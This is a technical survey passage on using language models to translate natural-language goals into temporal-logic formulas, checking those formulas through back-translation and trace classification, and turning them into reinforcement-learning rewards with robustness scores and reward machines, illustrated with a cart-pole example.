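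In the LTL study, 50 online workers who were not expected to know any LTL worked on three problems about coloured lights. The candidates were formulas that people with LTL training had written in the earlier studies of misconceptions. One problem, which was close to the cart goal, described a red light that is on for zero or more states, then goes off and stays off. The wrong candidates included F G ¬r, which lets the light flicker before it goes off permanently.

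The workers ended with the right formula 56.0% of the time (84 of 150). In two earlier studies, the trained people wrote the right formula for the same problems 43.3% and 44.0% of the time. This is encouraging, but the comparison favours the tool because the trained people had to compose a formula, whereas the workers only had to classify traces, and the right formula was always among the candidates. Most of the advantage came from one problem, about a light that is on in exactly one state. The differences on the other two problems were not statistically significant.

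Classifying traces also took a fair amount of work. According to the slides by Prasad and colleagues, participants classified a median of 13 traces with nine candidates, 10 with seven and 8 with three.

The option of ending with no formula proved valuable. In a separate study on regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, Prasad and colleagues included a problem with no correct candidate. Of the people who chose from a list, 26% correctly answered that none of the patterns fitted. Of those who classified examples, 70% reached that answer if they could see the patterns and 66% if they could not.

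Both methods depend on having the right alternative formulas to compare. If a language model translates the cart goal five times and writes G F p every time, no trace separates the five formulas, so nobody sees the trace in which the cart swings. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a system with this weakness. The system generates several LTLf candidates and the traces that separate them, but its checks pass automatically if the candidates all agree. It also uses panels of language models instead of the person to judge the traces. These models can assess whether a trace fits the sentence, but they don't have access to anything the person left out of it.

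Prasad and colleagues suggest adding candidates that contain mistakes people are known to make. For the cart goal, this means including F p, G F p, F G p and G p on the list, whatever the translator produced.

DialogueSTL, which Mohammadinejad, Thomason and Deshmukh introduced in 2022, combines questions to the user with a few demonstrations of the task. If the user demonstrates a cart that starts outside the band, enters it and stays, the run satisfies F p, G F p and F G p, so it rules out only G p. A demonstration of good behaviour can rule out a formula that is too strong but never one that is too weak. Since an agent can exploit a formula that is too weak, the user also has to answer questions or show examples of bad behaviour.

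### Asking first, or declining to translate

Some systems try to clarify the requirement before translating it. ClarifySTL, from Fang and colleagues, looks for vague or ambiguous parts, prompts the user to clarify them and then translates the completed requirement. For the cart, the user would need to specify how close "near" is and how soon the cart has to settle. This prevents the translator from choosing the 0.5 and the five seconds without the user's input.

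A clear sentence can still produce a wrong formula, as Ye and Yin (2026) point out in *Feedback Makes Perfect*. In the ClarifySTL example with the 30-second period, the user had explained when the period began, but the formula started it at time 0.

The translator can also decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. SCP-NL2TL (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combines this with a check on meaning, using a statistical method called conformal prediction. In general, the method scores a system's confidence on examples with known answers and chooses a cut-off that keeps errors below a set rate. The system then answers only when its score meets the cut-off. The guarantee holds only if new sentences resemble the examples used to choose the cut-off. It covers agreement with reference formulas, and the score would not fall if someone meant something unusual by an ordinary sentence.

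Having the translator decline some requirements makes sense for an engineer who has hundreds of them and can write the rejected ones by hand. But someone whose only goal is to control a cart would still have no formula if the translator declined it.

### Reading the formula back in English

Back-translation lets the person check the formula without reading any logic. In September 2026, Ye and Yin published the largest study of it so far, using a procedure that runs in a loop.

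1. A language model translates the requirement into an STL formula.
2. A back-translator restates the formula in English. It receives only the formula, so it cannot hide a mistake by repeating what the person wrote.
3. The person compares the restatement with the intention and either accepts it or explains in English what is wrong.
4. The translator uses the correction to write a new formula. The loop ends when the person accepts or after ten rounds.

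In one example, a projector blind has to remain closed for the next five minutes. The translator wrote F[0,300], which was restated as the blind being closed "at some point within the next 300 seconds". After a correction that the blind must stay closed throughout, the next formula used G[0,300]. The same kind of restatement would reveal that a formula for the cart had left out "stays".

Keeping the requirement from the back-translator is a sensible precaution. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), the language model instead explains its own formula by matching each part to a part of the requirement. This explanation is easy to read, but a model that has seen the requirement may describe what the formula should mean instead of what it does mean.

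The wording matters too. "Always eventually near" restates G F p faithfully, but few people would notice a problem with it. "The cart may keep leaving, as long as it always comes back" is much harder to misread.

The main experiment used 500 requirements that experts wrote about driving, warehouse vehicles, drones and smart homes. Seven language models translated them, first in a single attempt and then with up to ten rounds of feedback. A smaller study with real users covered 40 requirements for each model.

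| Translator | Correct on first attempt | Accepted by automated judge within ten rounds | Accepted by real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.8% | 7.8% | 3 of 40 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.6% | 48.0% | 20 of 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 76.0% | 25 of 40 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.4% | 98.0% | 40 of 40 |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 81.4% | 99.0% | 38 of 40 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 89.0% | 99.2% | 37 of 40 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 88.6% | 99.2% | 39 of 40 |

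The smallest model could not use the corrections. Asked to keep a fan running for 240 seconds, it wrote a formula with no time limit and repeated it through all ten rounds. The four strongest models needed fewer than 0.5 corrections per requirement on average.

Ye and Yin argue that single attempts have reached a ceiling of about 89% because the requirement does not contain everything the person intends. Their data support this, but the height of the ceiling depends on how they built the test. Of the 500 requirements, 43 lacked information that the formula needed. A translator that got the other 457 right but never guessed the missing details correctly would score 91.4%, so the best models were already close to that limit. Ye and Yin caution that their mix of requirements should not be taken as typical of real projects.

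In one version of the experiment, the translator was told only that its formula was wrong and had to try again. This tested whether the corrections or the extra attempts helped.

| Translator | "Wrong, try again" | Specific corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.5% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.9% | 99.5% |

These scores come from a separate subset of requirements and measure whether the final formula was correct. With the uninformative message, the models did little better than their first attempts in the main experiment. The content of the corrections therefore explains most of the improvement.

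### Acceptance is not correctness

The percentages after feedback in the main experiment depend on language models, which acted as judge and user by comparing each restatement with the requirement and writing the corrections. For the 43 incomplete requirements, they worked from a version that an expert had completed. The two columns in the main table measure different things. First-attempt accuracy is the share of first formulas that matched the intended meaning, while "closed-loop accuracy" is the share of requirements for which the judge accepted a formula within ten rounds.

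Ye and Yin tested the judge on 400 formulas that experts had labelled, and it agreed with the experts on 398. Experts also reviewed 634 formulas that the loop had accepted and found 629 correct. These results are strong, but two of the accepted formulas printed in the paper look wrong.

In one, a car's hazard lights have to start flashing within 0.5 seconds whenever the driver presses a switch or an emergency call goes out. The accepted formula has the form

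$$(\textit{switch} \rightarrow F_{[0,0.5]}\,\textit{flash}) \wedge (\textit{call} \rightarrow F_{[0,0.5]}\,\textit{flash})$$

The formula has no G at the front, so the lights can stay off if the driver presses the switch a minute later. This is the missing "always" error again, and a procedure designed to catch it failed to do so.

The other example has almost the same structure as the cart goal. A drone has to reach an altitude band within 40 seconds and then stay in it for five minutes. The translator's first formula was equivalent to F[0,40] G[0,300] *band*, which is a reasonable translation. The simulated user rejected it, and seven rounds later the judge accepted

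$$\neg \textit{band}\; U_{[0,40]}\; (\textit{band} \wedge G_{[0,300]}\,\textit{band})$$

With the usual meaning of "until", this is the "eager" reading of "eventually", so a drone that enters the band, slips out and settles a few seconds later fails. But the paper defines "until" so that the left side must hold up to and including the moment when the right side becomes true. The drone would have to be outside the band and inside it at once, so the accepted formula is unsatisfiable. The check in this section that takes the least work would have caught this.

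These examples were chosen to show difficult conversations, so they do not contradict the audit's 0.8% error rate. They show that a judge can reject a good formula and then accept a bad one. Errors in the restatement can also block a good formula. In one case, the back-translator kept rendering "greater than" as "not equal to", so a correct formula failed ten times in a row.

Ye and Yin also tested the effect of a judge that wrongly accepts bad formulas 10% of the time. With Qwen2.5-7B, 92.0% of requirements then ended in acceptance, but the share with a correct formula fell from 76.0% to 62.5%. The acceptance rate alone would therefore have made the system look better than it was.

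In the study with real users, people accepted a formula in 202 of 280 sessions (72.1%). The four strongest translators account for 154 of those, out of 160 sessions. The expert audit covered formulas that the automated judge had accepted, and the paper gives no comparable figure for the 202 that people accepted. The user study therefore shows that people can quickly agree on a formula with a good translator, but not how often that formula was right.

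### Why people do badly at a similar task

Earlier experiments give reason to be careful about relying on human approval of a formula. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people to check STL formulas for a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each participant saw 30 cases, each with a starting position and a formula that restricted how the blue team could move. They had to decide whether the formula was valid (every plan that satisfied it would win), could not be satisfied by any plan, or allowed blue to lose.

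Participants were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 points, compared with 33% for random guessing among three answers. Neither translating the symbols into English text nor drawing the formula as a decision tree significantly improved the results, although participants preferred the English text. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were very confident whether they were right or wrong.

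Participants also tended to approve formulas, which is a dangerous bias. They usually recognised valid formulas, but when a formula allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to correct this by making people work through examples. Fifty-five adults each judged ten formulas, again by deciding whether an agent that obeyed the formula would always win. One group only gave answers. The other two also had to draw three winning paths before answering "valid" or one losing path before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, software checked that each path satisfied the formula.

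| Group | Correct |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 62% |
| Drew paths, no feedback | 66% |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The overall average was 65%, but this does not show that active learning raised accuracy from 45%, because the new experiment had two possible answers instead of three, so guessing would give 50%. The group that drew nothing also scored almost as well as the others. The exercise has a built-in weakness too, since three winning paths don't prove that a formula is valid when a single losing path among the rest would make it invalid.

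The capture-the-flag experiment set people a different task from the back-translation loop, so these results need not conflict with how easily people accepted a good translator's restatements. In the back-translation loop, a person reads "from second 5 to second 10, the cart is within 0.5 of the centre" and compares it with what they already want. In the capture-the-flag experiment, a person has to imagine every behaviour that the formula permits and look for a bad one. Putting the formula into English helps with the comparison but doesn't make the search any easier.

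For the same reason, a person's approval of the restatement is weak evidence that the formula leaves nothing out. Someone who wants a cart near the centre will probably agree with the sentence above and never think about the pole, because neither the restatement nor the original request mentions it. To notice the omission, they would have to ask what else the cart could do while staying near the centre.

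Back-translation asks people to accept or revise a single formula, so their tendency to approve is another concern. Siu and colleagues recommend asking people which of several formulas is valid, and also showing them example behaviours along with the formula. PICK comes close to this by having a computer search for the behaviour that matters, so the person only has to judge it.

Traces that show only the predicates in the formula can also hide an omission. A table of "inside" and "outside" values leaves out the pole, and comparing two formulas that both ignore the pole won't reveal the problem. Animations of the whole cart and pole in runs that satisfy the formula would help, with Gymnasium's early stopping switched off so that a fallen pole can appear. A person who sees the cart parked at the centre with the pole hanging beneath it will object immediately, and the designer can add the missing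 condition before training.

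## Rewarding the margin of satisfaction

A trace either satisfies a formula or violates it. A designer could give a reward of 1 for satisfaction and 0 for violation, so that the expected reward equals the satisfaction probability. But an untrained agent might go through thousands of episodes without receiving any reward, and a cart that stops a centimetre outside the band would get the same 0 as one that runs off the track. Robustness instead measures the margin by which a trace satisfies or violates the formula, so a near miss scores higher than a large one.

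### Computing the margin

The calculation starts with the predicates and works outwards. For p, which means that the cart is within 0.5 of the centre, the margin at step t is

$$\rho(p, t) = 0.5 - |x_t|$$

This is positive inside the band and negative outside it. Each operator then combines the margins of its parts. If n is the last step of the trace, the rules are

$$\begin{aligned}
\rho(\neg\varphi, t) &= -\rho(\varphi, t) \\
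\rho(\varphi \wedge \psi, t) &= \min\big(\rho(\varphi, t),\, \rho(\psi, t)\big) \\
\rho(\varphi \vee \psi, t) &= \max\big(\rho(\varphi, t),\, \rho(\psi, t)\big) \\
\rho(G\,\varphi, t) &= \min_{t \le t' \le n} \rho(\varphi, t') \\
\rho(F\,\varphi, t) &= \max_{t \le t' \le n} \rho(\varphi, t')
\end{aligned}$$

"And" takes the minimum because two joint requirements are only as safe as the weaker one. "Always" also takes the minimum, because it applies "and" across time steps. With a time limit [a,b], the minimum or maximum at step t covers only steps t + a to t + b. The score of a trace is the formula's value at step 0.

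Here is an invented trace of six steps in which the cart starts outside the band.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from centre | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Margin of p | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| G p, from this step on | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| G[0,2] p, this step and the next two | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | – | – |

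- G p scores −0.4, the lowest margin in the trace. Step 0 fixes it.
- F p scores 0.4, the highest margin. Step 3 fixes it, and step 5 ties.
- F G p scores 0.4, the highest value in the G p row. Step 5 fixes it, because the best "rest of the trace" is the last step alone.
- F[0,3] G[0,2] p scores 0.3. The best window runs from step 3 to step 5, and its weakest step is step 4.

A positive score means that the trace satisfies the formula, and a negative score means that it violates it. A score of exactly zero counts as satisfaction in Kapoor and colleagues' paper, but not in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020). Aksaray and colleagues explain what the size of the score means. If the score is 0.3, the cart's position could shift by any amount less than 0.3 at each step and the trace would still satisfy the formula.

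### The score depends on the past

Suppose two carts are both at x = 0.3, with the same velocity and pole angle. One has already been at 0.1, so its score for F p so far is 0.4. The other has just come in from farther out, so its score is 0.2. No function of the current state can give both numbers, so robustness is not a Markov reward.

The best action can also depend on how much time is left. Aksaray and colleagues give the example of an agent at x = 2 that has to get past x = 3 at least once before a deadline. With one step left, it should head straight for the target, but at the start the best policy may move away first.

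Before the episode ends, the final score is still unknown, so *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) uses an interval that must contain it. After step 2 of the trace above, the final score of F[0,3] G[0,2] p could still be from −0.4 to 0.5. After step 4, it must lie between 0.2 and 0.3, so the cart has already succeeded.

One workaround is to give the whole score at the end of the episode, but then the agent gets no information about which actions helped. Jones et al. and Aksaray et al. instead include the history in the state. If the inner part of the formula needs τ steps of data, the new state is the sequence of the last τ original states. This works for short windows, but G[0,100] p needs about 100 steps. Even if the designer divided the track into only ten cells and ignored the pole, there would be up to 10¹⁰⁰ histories. The cart's physics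 rules out most of them, but far too many remain for a method that learns a separate value for each.

A second obstacle is that standard algorithms add up rewards, while "eventually" takes a maximum. Aksaray and colleagues deal with this by approximation. The maximum of several numbers is close to

$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_i e^{\beta r_i}$$

when β is large. The logarithm rises whenever the sum inside it rises, so the agent can maximise the sum, which amounts to a reward of exp(βr) at each step.

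Saxena and colleagues avoid storing any history by making the reward depend on the time. They take the margin at the present step and add a "funnel", a quantity that shrinks as the deadline approaches. For G[250,500] p on the Gymnasium cart, their recipe reduces to

$$r_t = \gamma(t) - |x_t|$$

where γ(t) is the half-width of the band in which the reward is positive. With a typical setting, the band starts at 2.4, the full track, narrows to about 1.1 at step 125 and reaches 0.5 at step 250. By step 500 it is down to 0.11, much stricter than the formula. The policy receives the time as an extra input.

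In a test with a simulated wheeled robot, the agent learned the task with the funnel and failed without it. This is harder to explain than it looks. γ(t) depends only on the clock, so in episodes of equal length it adds the same total to every policy's return, and the best policy is the same with or without it. The funnel may simply have made training easier, or it may have removed an incentive to end episodes early. Either way, what the agent maximises in this example is the sum of its present margins from step 0 onwards, although G[250,500] p requires nothing in the first five seconds. (The funnel does affect which policy is best when time windows overlap, since the method then takes the smallest of several rewards.)

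*Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) builds its reward from a "spatiotemporal tube" and aims to cover all of Signal Temporal Logic, whereas Saxena and colleagues handle only some combinations of operators. Bozkurt and colleagues use an automaton as the memory, an approach the next section covers.

### Most steps don't count

A cart that stays at 0.9 for an entire episode scores −0.4 on G p. A cart that starts at 0.9, goes straight to the centre and stays there gets the same score, because the minimum depends only on the worst step. An agent that progressed from the first behaviour to the second would therefore see no change in its reward. *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (2021) lists the missing property as "shadow-lifting", meaning that the score rises with partial progress.

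Smoothing lets the other steps count a little. Li, Ma and Belta (2017), in *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, use the approximation above for maximums and its mirror image for minimums:

$$\min(r_1, \dots, r_N) \approx -\frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-\beta r_i}$$

On the six-step trace, the smooth approximation gives G p a score of −0.405 with β = 10 and −1.70 with β = 1, compared with the true −0.4. The error is at most log(N)/β, so increasing β improves accuracy but also brings back the sharp corners that smoothing was meant to remove.

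The direction of the smoothing error matters more than its size, because a positive score still guarantees success if the smoothed minimum is never above the true one. *Prescribed Performance Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017) points out that this holds for "and". However, the score can be negative even when the goal is met. With β = 1, two margins of 0.5 combine to −0.19, so a perfectly centred cart would appear to fail.

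A smoothed maximum errs the other way. Suppose the cart sits at 0.55 for a whole episode, just outside the band. Its true score for F p is −0.05. With β = 9, the value in the 2017 paper's main results, the smoothed score over 501 time points is about 0.64, so the agent would receive a positive reward even though the cart never entered the band.

The 2017 experiments used a simulated car that had to reach a goal and avoid an obstacle, with 200 steps per episode. The car met the specification after about 30 rounds of training, or about 50 when it had to visit three goals in order. On the harder task, the smoothed method learned faster and ended with a better policy than an earlier algorithm that used the exact score. The comparison used exact robustness, so smoothing errors did not inflate the results.

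However, the paper prints the wrong smoothed reward for the first task. The formula is "eventually reach the goal and always avoid the obstacle", but the printed expression takes one smoothed minimum over every step and every condition. This is the score for *always* being in the goal, and it can never be positive for a car that starts outside the goal. The paper explains that the intermediate logarithms and exponentials cancel, but they cancel that way only between two minimums or two maximums, and this formula has a maximum inside a minimum. If the code contained the same expression, the agent trained on a stricter task than the formula describes, though it would still have had good reason to drive to the goal.

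Another smooth version, which *Learning Biomolecular Models using Signal Temporal Logic* (2024) applies to "and", is a weighted average in which lower margins get more weight:

$$\frac{s_1 e^{-\nu s_1} + s_2 e^{-\nu s_2}}{e^{-\nu s_1} + e^{-\nu s_2}}$$

The smooth minimum is exact when the two margins are equal, but it can count a violated requirement as satisfied. For margins of −0.1 and 0.4, it gives −0.097 with ν = 10 but 0.09 with ν = 1, which is positive even though one requirement is violated.

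*Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) moves further from minimums and maximums by averaging. A plain average can give "always" the wrong sign. The six margins in the table average 0.13, which is positive even though the cart spends the first two steps outside the band. An averaged score can keep the right sign if, whenever there are violations, it sums only those and divides by the total number of steps. For G p that gives (−0.4 − 0.1)/6, or about −0.08, and the score improves if the cart spends less time outside the band.

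### Metres against radians

The cart formula also requires the pole to stay up, which puts a distance and an angle into the same minimum. The limits are 0.5 metres from the centre for the cart and 12° of lean for the pole. In one possible state, the cart is 0.3 metres from the centre and the pole is upright. In another, the cart is centred and the pole leans 3°.

| How the designer measures | Cart at 0.3, pole upright | Cart centred, pole at 3° |
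|---|---|---|
| Metres and radians | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Metres and degrees | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Share of each limit still unused | 0.40 | 0.75 |

With distance in metres, the first state scores higher if angles are in radians, but the second scores higher if they are in degrees, even though the cart itself is unchanged. Changing units cannot turn a positive margin negative, so it doesn't affect whether the goal counts as satisfied. It can still affect what the agent learns, because the agent learns from the size of the reward as well as its sign.

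The formula that Kapoor and colleagues used on their cart has this problem. It allows 0.1 for position and 12° for the pole, and they note that its score can never exceed 0.1, the position margin when the cart is centred. With the cart centred, the pole can lean 6.3° before the score drops if the angle is measured in radians. If it is measured in degrees, the pole can lean 11.9°, so the score starts to drop only 0.1° before the pole reaches its limit.

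*Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) notes that such a mixed score has no direct physical meaning, a weakness the standard definition of robustness has always had. It recommends dividing each quantity by its known operating range, much as the last row of the table does. This makes the numbers comparable, but the designer still chooses how much lean counts the same as a given amount of drift. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) warns that a scaled score may rank two traces in the opposite order from the unscaled one.

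### A better average can mean more failures

Suppose one policy ends half its episodes with a margin of 0.4 and the other half with −0.1, for an average of 0.15, while a second policy ends every episode with 0.1. An agent that maximises expected robustness prefers the first policy, even though it fails in half its episodes and the second never fails. For G p, the cart's greatest distance from the centre is 0.1 in half of the first policy's episodes and 0.6 in the rest, while under the second policy it is 0.4 in every episode. The person who asked for a cart that stays within 0.5 of the centre would want the second policy.

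Jones and colleagues argue for expected robustness. They prove that for certain systems and "eventually" formulas, the policy with the highest expected robustness also has the highest satisfaction probability. In their two robot simulations, training on robustness did better on both measures. Robustness can also distinguish between policies when none can satisfy the formula. Every policy then has a satisfaction probability of 0, but the one that comes closest to satisfying the formula still has the highest expected robustness.

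These are good reasons to train on robustness, especially early on, but the two policies above show that the proof doesn't extend to systems in general. A year later, Aksaray and colleagues formulated the two objectives as separate problems.

The exponential rewards from the smoothing trick change the preference again, encouraging risk-taking for "eventually" and caution for "always". With β = 10, the "eventually" reward at the step that determines the score is exp(βr), which gives the risky policy an average of 27.5 and the steady one 2.7. For "always", the reward at that step is −exp(−βr), which gives the risky policy an average of −1.37 and the steady one −0.37.

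A designer can reduce the problem by capping the margin. With a cap of 0.1, the risky policy averages 0, which is below the steady policy's 0.1. But a policy with frequent tiny violations can still score higher than a more reliable one. The choice between policies should depend on how often each one satisfies the formula, whatever reward the agent trained on.

### The TLTL experiments

In 2016, Li and colleagues ran an early test of whether robustness could replace hand-written rewards on robots with continuous movements. Their agents received the exact robustness score once, at the end of each episode. The researchers compared this reward with two hand-written ones. The first gave fixed amounts, such as 5 near the goal and −2 inside an obstacle. The second was a weighted sum of distances, and they searched for the best weights.

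When the simulated arm had to stay at a goal and avoid obstacles, the weighted sum did about as well as robustness. The "stay" part tested only the last step. When the arm had to visit three goals in order, robustness did much better, and the agent with fixed rewards learned nothing useful. The paper measured success by robustness itself, which favours the agent trained on it.

The test on a real robot was more convincing. A Baxter robot had to put a piece of bread into a toaster slot without hitting the toaster or the table, keeping its gripper closed until it reached the slot and open afterwards. After training with robustness as the reward, it succeeded in all ten trials. With a hand-tuned distance reward, it never learned when to open the gripper.

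The gripper's position ran from 0 to 100, so the authors rescaled its margin by hand to match the others. They warned that without rescaling, the agent might optimize only one part of the task.

Deriving the reward from the formula should be mechanical, but it is easy to swap a minimum and a maximum. "Never touch the table or the toaster" requires the smaller of the two clearances. The printed toast reward uses the larger, so a gripper inside the toaster would still get a positive score for that part as long as it was clear of the table. Saxena and colleagues make a similar mistake with a pendulum that must be both upright and still. Their printed margin is 0.05 − min(|θ|, |ω|), where ω is the angular velocity, and it is at its maximum even when the pendulum hangs motionless, straight down. The min should be a max. The reported behaviour suggests that both errors are only in print, but a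 designer who copied either formula would train on the wrong task.

### Quantitative reward monitors

Adalat and Belardinelli (AAAI 2026) reward the margin at every step instead of only at the end. Their quantitative reward monitor is a small state machine with registers, which are stored numbers that it updates as the trace grows. For F p, a register holds the highest value of p so far, and for G p, the lowest. At each step, the reward is the formula's value on the trace so far, multiplied by a weight that the designer chooses. If a task has several formulas, their rewards are added together. Once the agent violates a safety formula, the monitor replaces all rewards with a fixed amount, zero or negative, for the rest of the episode.

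Values run from 0 to 1, so the designer has to scale each predicate. For the cart, a natural choice is v = 1 − |x|/0.5 inside the band and 0 outside. "Not" becomes 1 − v, while "and", "or", F and G use minimums and maximums as before.

For F G p, the register turns out to be unnecessary. After step n, the running value is

$$\max_{0 \le i \le n} \; \min_{i \le j \le n} v_j$$

For i = n the minimum is vₙ, and every other minimum also includes step n, so none can exceed vₙ. The running value is therefore vₙ, the current value of p. G F p gives the same result, as it does for the true-or-false verdict on a finite trace. Adalat and Belardinelli use this simplification in their construction and store only the latest value.

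The monitor for "eventually the cart stays near the centre" therefore rewards the agent for being near the centre now. This is an ordinary Markov reward and a fairly sensible one, because a cart collects more of it by staying. But the total measures average nearness, so a cart that keeps leaving the band can earn more than one that stays inside it. A cart parked at x = 0.4 satisfies F G p on an infinite trace and earns 0.2 per step, or 100 over 500 steps. The cart that swings between −0.8 and 0.8 every four seconds violates F G p and earns about 103. This happens partly because the floor at 0 removes any penalty for time outside the band. With the unscaled margin 0.5 − |x|, which can be negative, the parked cart averages 0.1 per step and the swinging cart about −0.01.

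Their own cart-pole task moves the goal from the centre to x = 2 and uses two formulas, F G *reach_goal* with weight 2 and G *balanced* with weight 4. *Balanced* falls from 1 when the pole is upright to 0 at 12°. *Reach_goal* is x/2 when x is above 0.01 and 0 otherwise. As printed, it has no upper limit, so the reward is highest just before the edge of the track, where the episode ends. A cart at x = 2.3 gets 1.15, compared with 1 at the goal.

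Unlike F G *reach_goal*, G *balanced* needs its register. If the pole once leans 6°, the lowest value so far is 0.5, and this part of the reward stays at or below 4 × 0.5 = 2 for the rest of the episode, even if the pole is upright again. The agent should have this information, because small wobbles no longer lower the reward and it could move faster. But the paper defines the agent's state as the cart's state and the monitor's state, without the registers. This part of the reward can then be 2 or 4 for the same agent state. The paper's proof that the agent needs no further memory assumes that the reward is Markov in this combined state, so the proof holds only if the state includes the registers.

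The experiments used 12 simulated tasks to compare a hand-written reward, a true-or-false monitor that gives reward only when a formula is true, and the quantitative monitor. On the cart task, the hand-written reward gave 1 per step plus up to 1 more for being close to the goal. Each agent trained on the cart for 500,000 steps in each of ten runs. The researchers measured task completion as the average of *reach_goal* and *balanced* at the last step of an episode, averaged over all of training.

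| Reward on the cart-pole task | Task completion |
|---|---|
| Hand-written | 44.7% |
| Quantitative monitor | 33.3% |
| True-or-false monitor | 30.9% |

None of the three met the paper's test for convergence. All three averages are low, since a cart that balanced its pole at the centre for the whole episode without approaching the goal would score about 50%. This is partly because the averages include the early episodes in which the pole soon falls. The measure is missing the same limit as the reward, so as printed, a cart that runs off the right-hand end with its pole upright scores more than 100%.

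The quantitative monitor beat the true-or-false one on 11 of the 12 tasks, sometimes by a wide margin. On Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, it scored 94.8% against 4.8%, but its specification there also rewarded speed, so the graded values may not explain the whole difference. The hand-written reward was best on nine tasks. Graded values give the agent more to learn from than a yes or no, but somebody has to design each scale, and on these tasks the resulting reward was usually no better than one written directly.

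## Rewarding progress through an automaton

A robustness score depends on the whole trace, but the agent usually needs only a few facts about the past. For "go to the left end, then return to the centre", it needs to know whether the cart has already been to the left end. A reward machine stores such facts. It is a finite automaton that runs alongside the system, changes state when certain events happen, and gives a reward at each step. A designer can draw one by hand, have a language model write one, or compile one from a formula.

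### A machine for "left end, then centre"

Let a mean that the cart is left of −1, and let p mean *near*, as before. The formula is F(a ∧ F p), and its machine has three stages.

| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outward | cart is left of −1 | Returning | 0 |
| Outward | anything else | Outward | 0 |
| Returning | cart is *near* | Finished | 1 |
| Returning | anything else | Returning | 0 |
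| Finished | anything | Finished | 0 |

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, define such a machine by its set of stages, its starting stage, a rule δᵤ for the next stage and a rule δᵣ for the reward. When the system moves from state s_t to s_{t+1}, the machine computes

$$u_{t+1} = \delta_u(u_t, s_{t+1}), \qquad r_t = \delta_r(u_t)(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

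A roll from −0.51 to −0.49 earns 1 in the Returning stage and 0 in the Outward stage, so the reward is not Markov in the cart's state alone. The remedy is to add the stage to the state, which gives a larger system called the product. Its states are pairs (s, u), and its transition probabilities are

$$P\big((s',u') \mid (s,u), a\big) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u, s') \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

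The next pair and the expected reward depend only on the current pair and the action, so the reward is now Markov and any standard algorithm can train on it. This doesn't require knowing the transition probabilities. *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng, 2024) describes building the product during training. Each time the cart moves, the program tests the predicates on the new state and the machine updates its stage. The trained controller has to keep running the machine too, because at x = 0 it should head left in the Outward stage but may stay put in the Finished stage.

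The stage often has far fewer possible values than the history it replaces. For F[0,250] G[0,100] p, storing recent states led to as many as 10¹⁰⁰ histories, even with a very coarse track. An automaton only has to count how many time points in a row the cart has satisfied p, up to 101, and record the time up to step 350, which gives at most about 36,000 combinations.

In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues compile formulas into reward machines in two steps. Existing software turns the formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy it, and the designer then assigns a reward for reaching an accepting state. In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the formula's length, but Camacho and colleagues note that the tools work well in practice.

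Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, train a neural network instead of building an automaton. The network predicts from the history so far whether the run will satisfy the specification, and the agent receives the network's internal features in place of the stage. The method beat automaton-based methods on simulated robot tasks. It also handles goals that no finite automaton can track, such as one event n times followed by another exactly n times. Their proof assumes that different stages give clearly different chances of success from the same state, which is doubtful early in training, when the agent has almost no chance from any stage. It also assumes that a run succeeds as soon as it reaches an accepting stage, which is true of F(a ∧ F p) but not of F G p.

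### Paying for partial progress

The machine in the table gives a reward only at the end of the trip, so an agent that never completes the trip gets no reward to learn from. One solution is to reuse experience across stages. The machine's response to a movement is known in every stage, so a roll from −0.51 to −0.49 in the Outward stage also shows the agent what reward the same roll would bring in the Returning stage. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) combines this with hindsight experience replay, which treats the place where a failed attempt ended as if it had been the goal. In the paper's continuous-control tests, the combination did better than reusing experience across stages did on its own.

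Another solution is to reward each completed stage, but this can change which policy is best. Kwon and colleagues give an example in which a robot has 25 steps to collect a blue flag and an orange flag, in either order, while avoiding a yellow one. Collecting each flag gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. A route that collects the blue flag at step 10 and then runs out of time has a return of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. A route that collects the orange flag at step 16 and the blue one at step 20 finishes the task, but its return is 0.9¹⁵ + 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.34.

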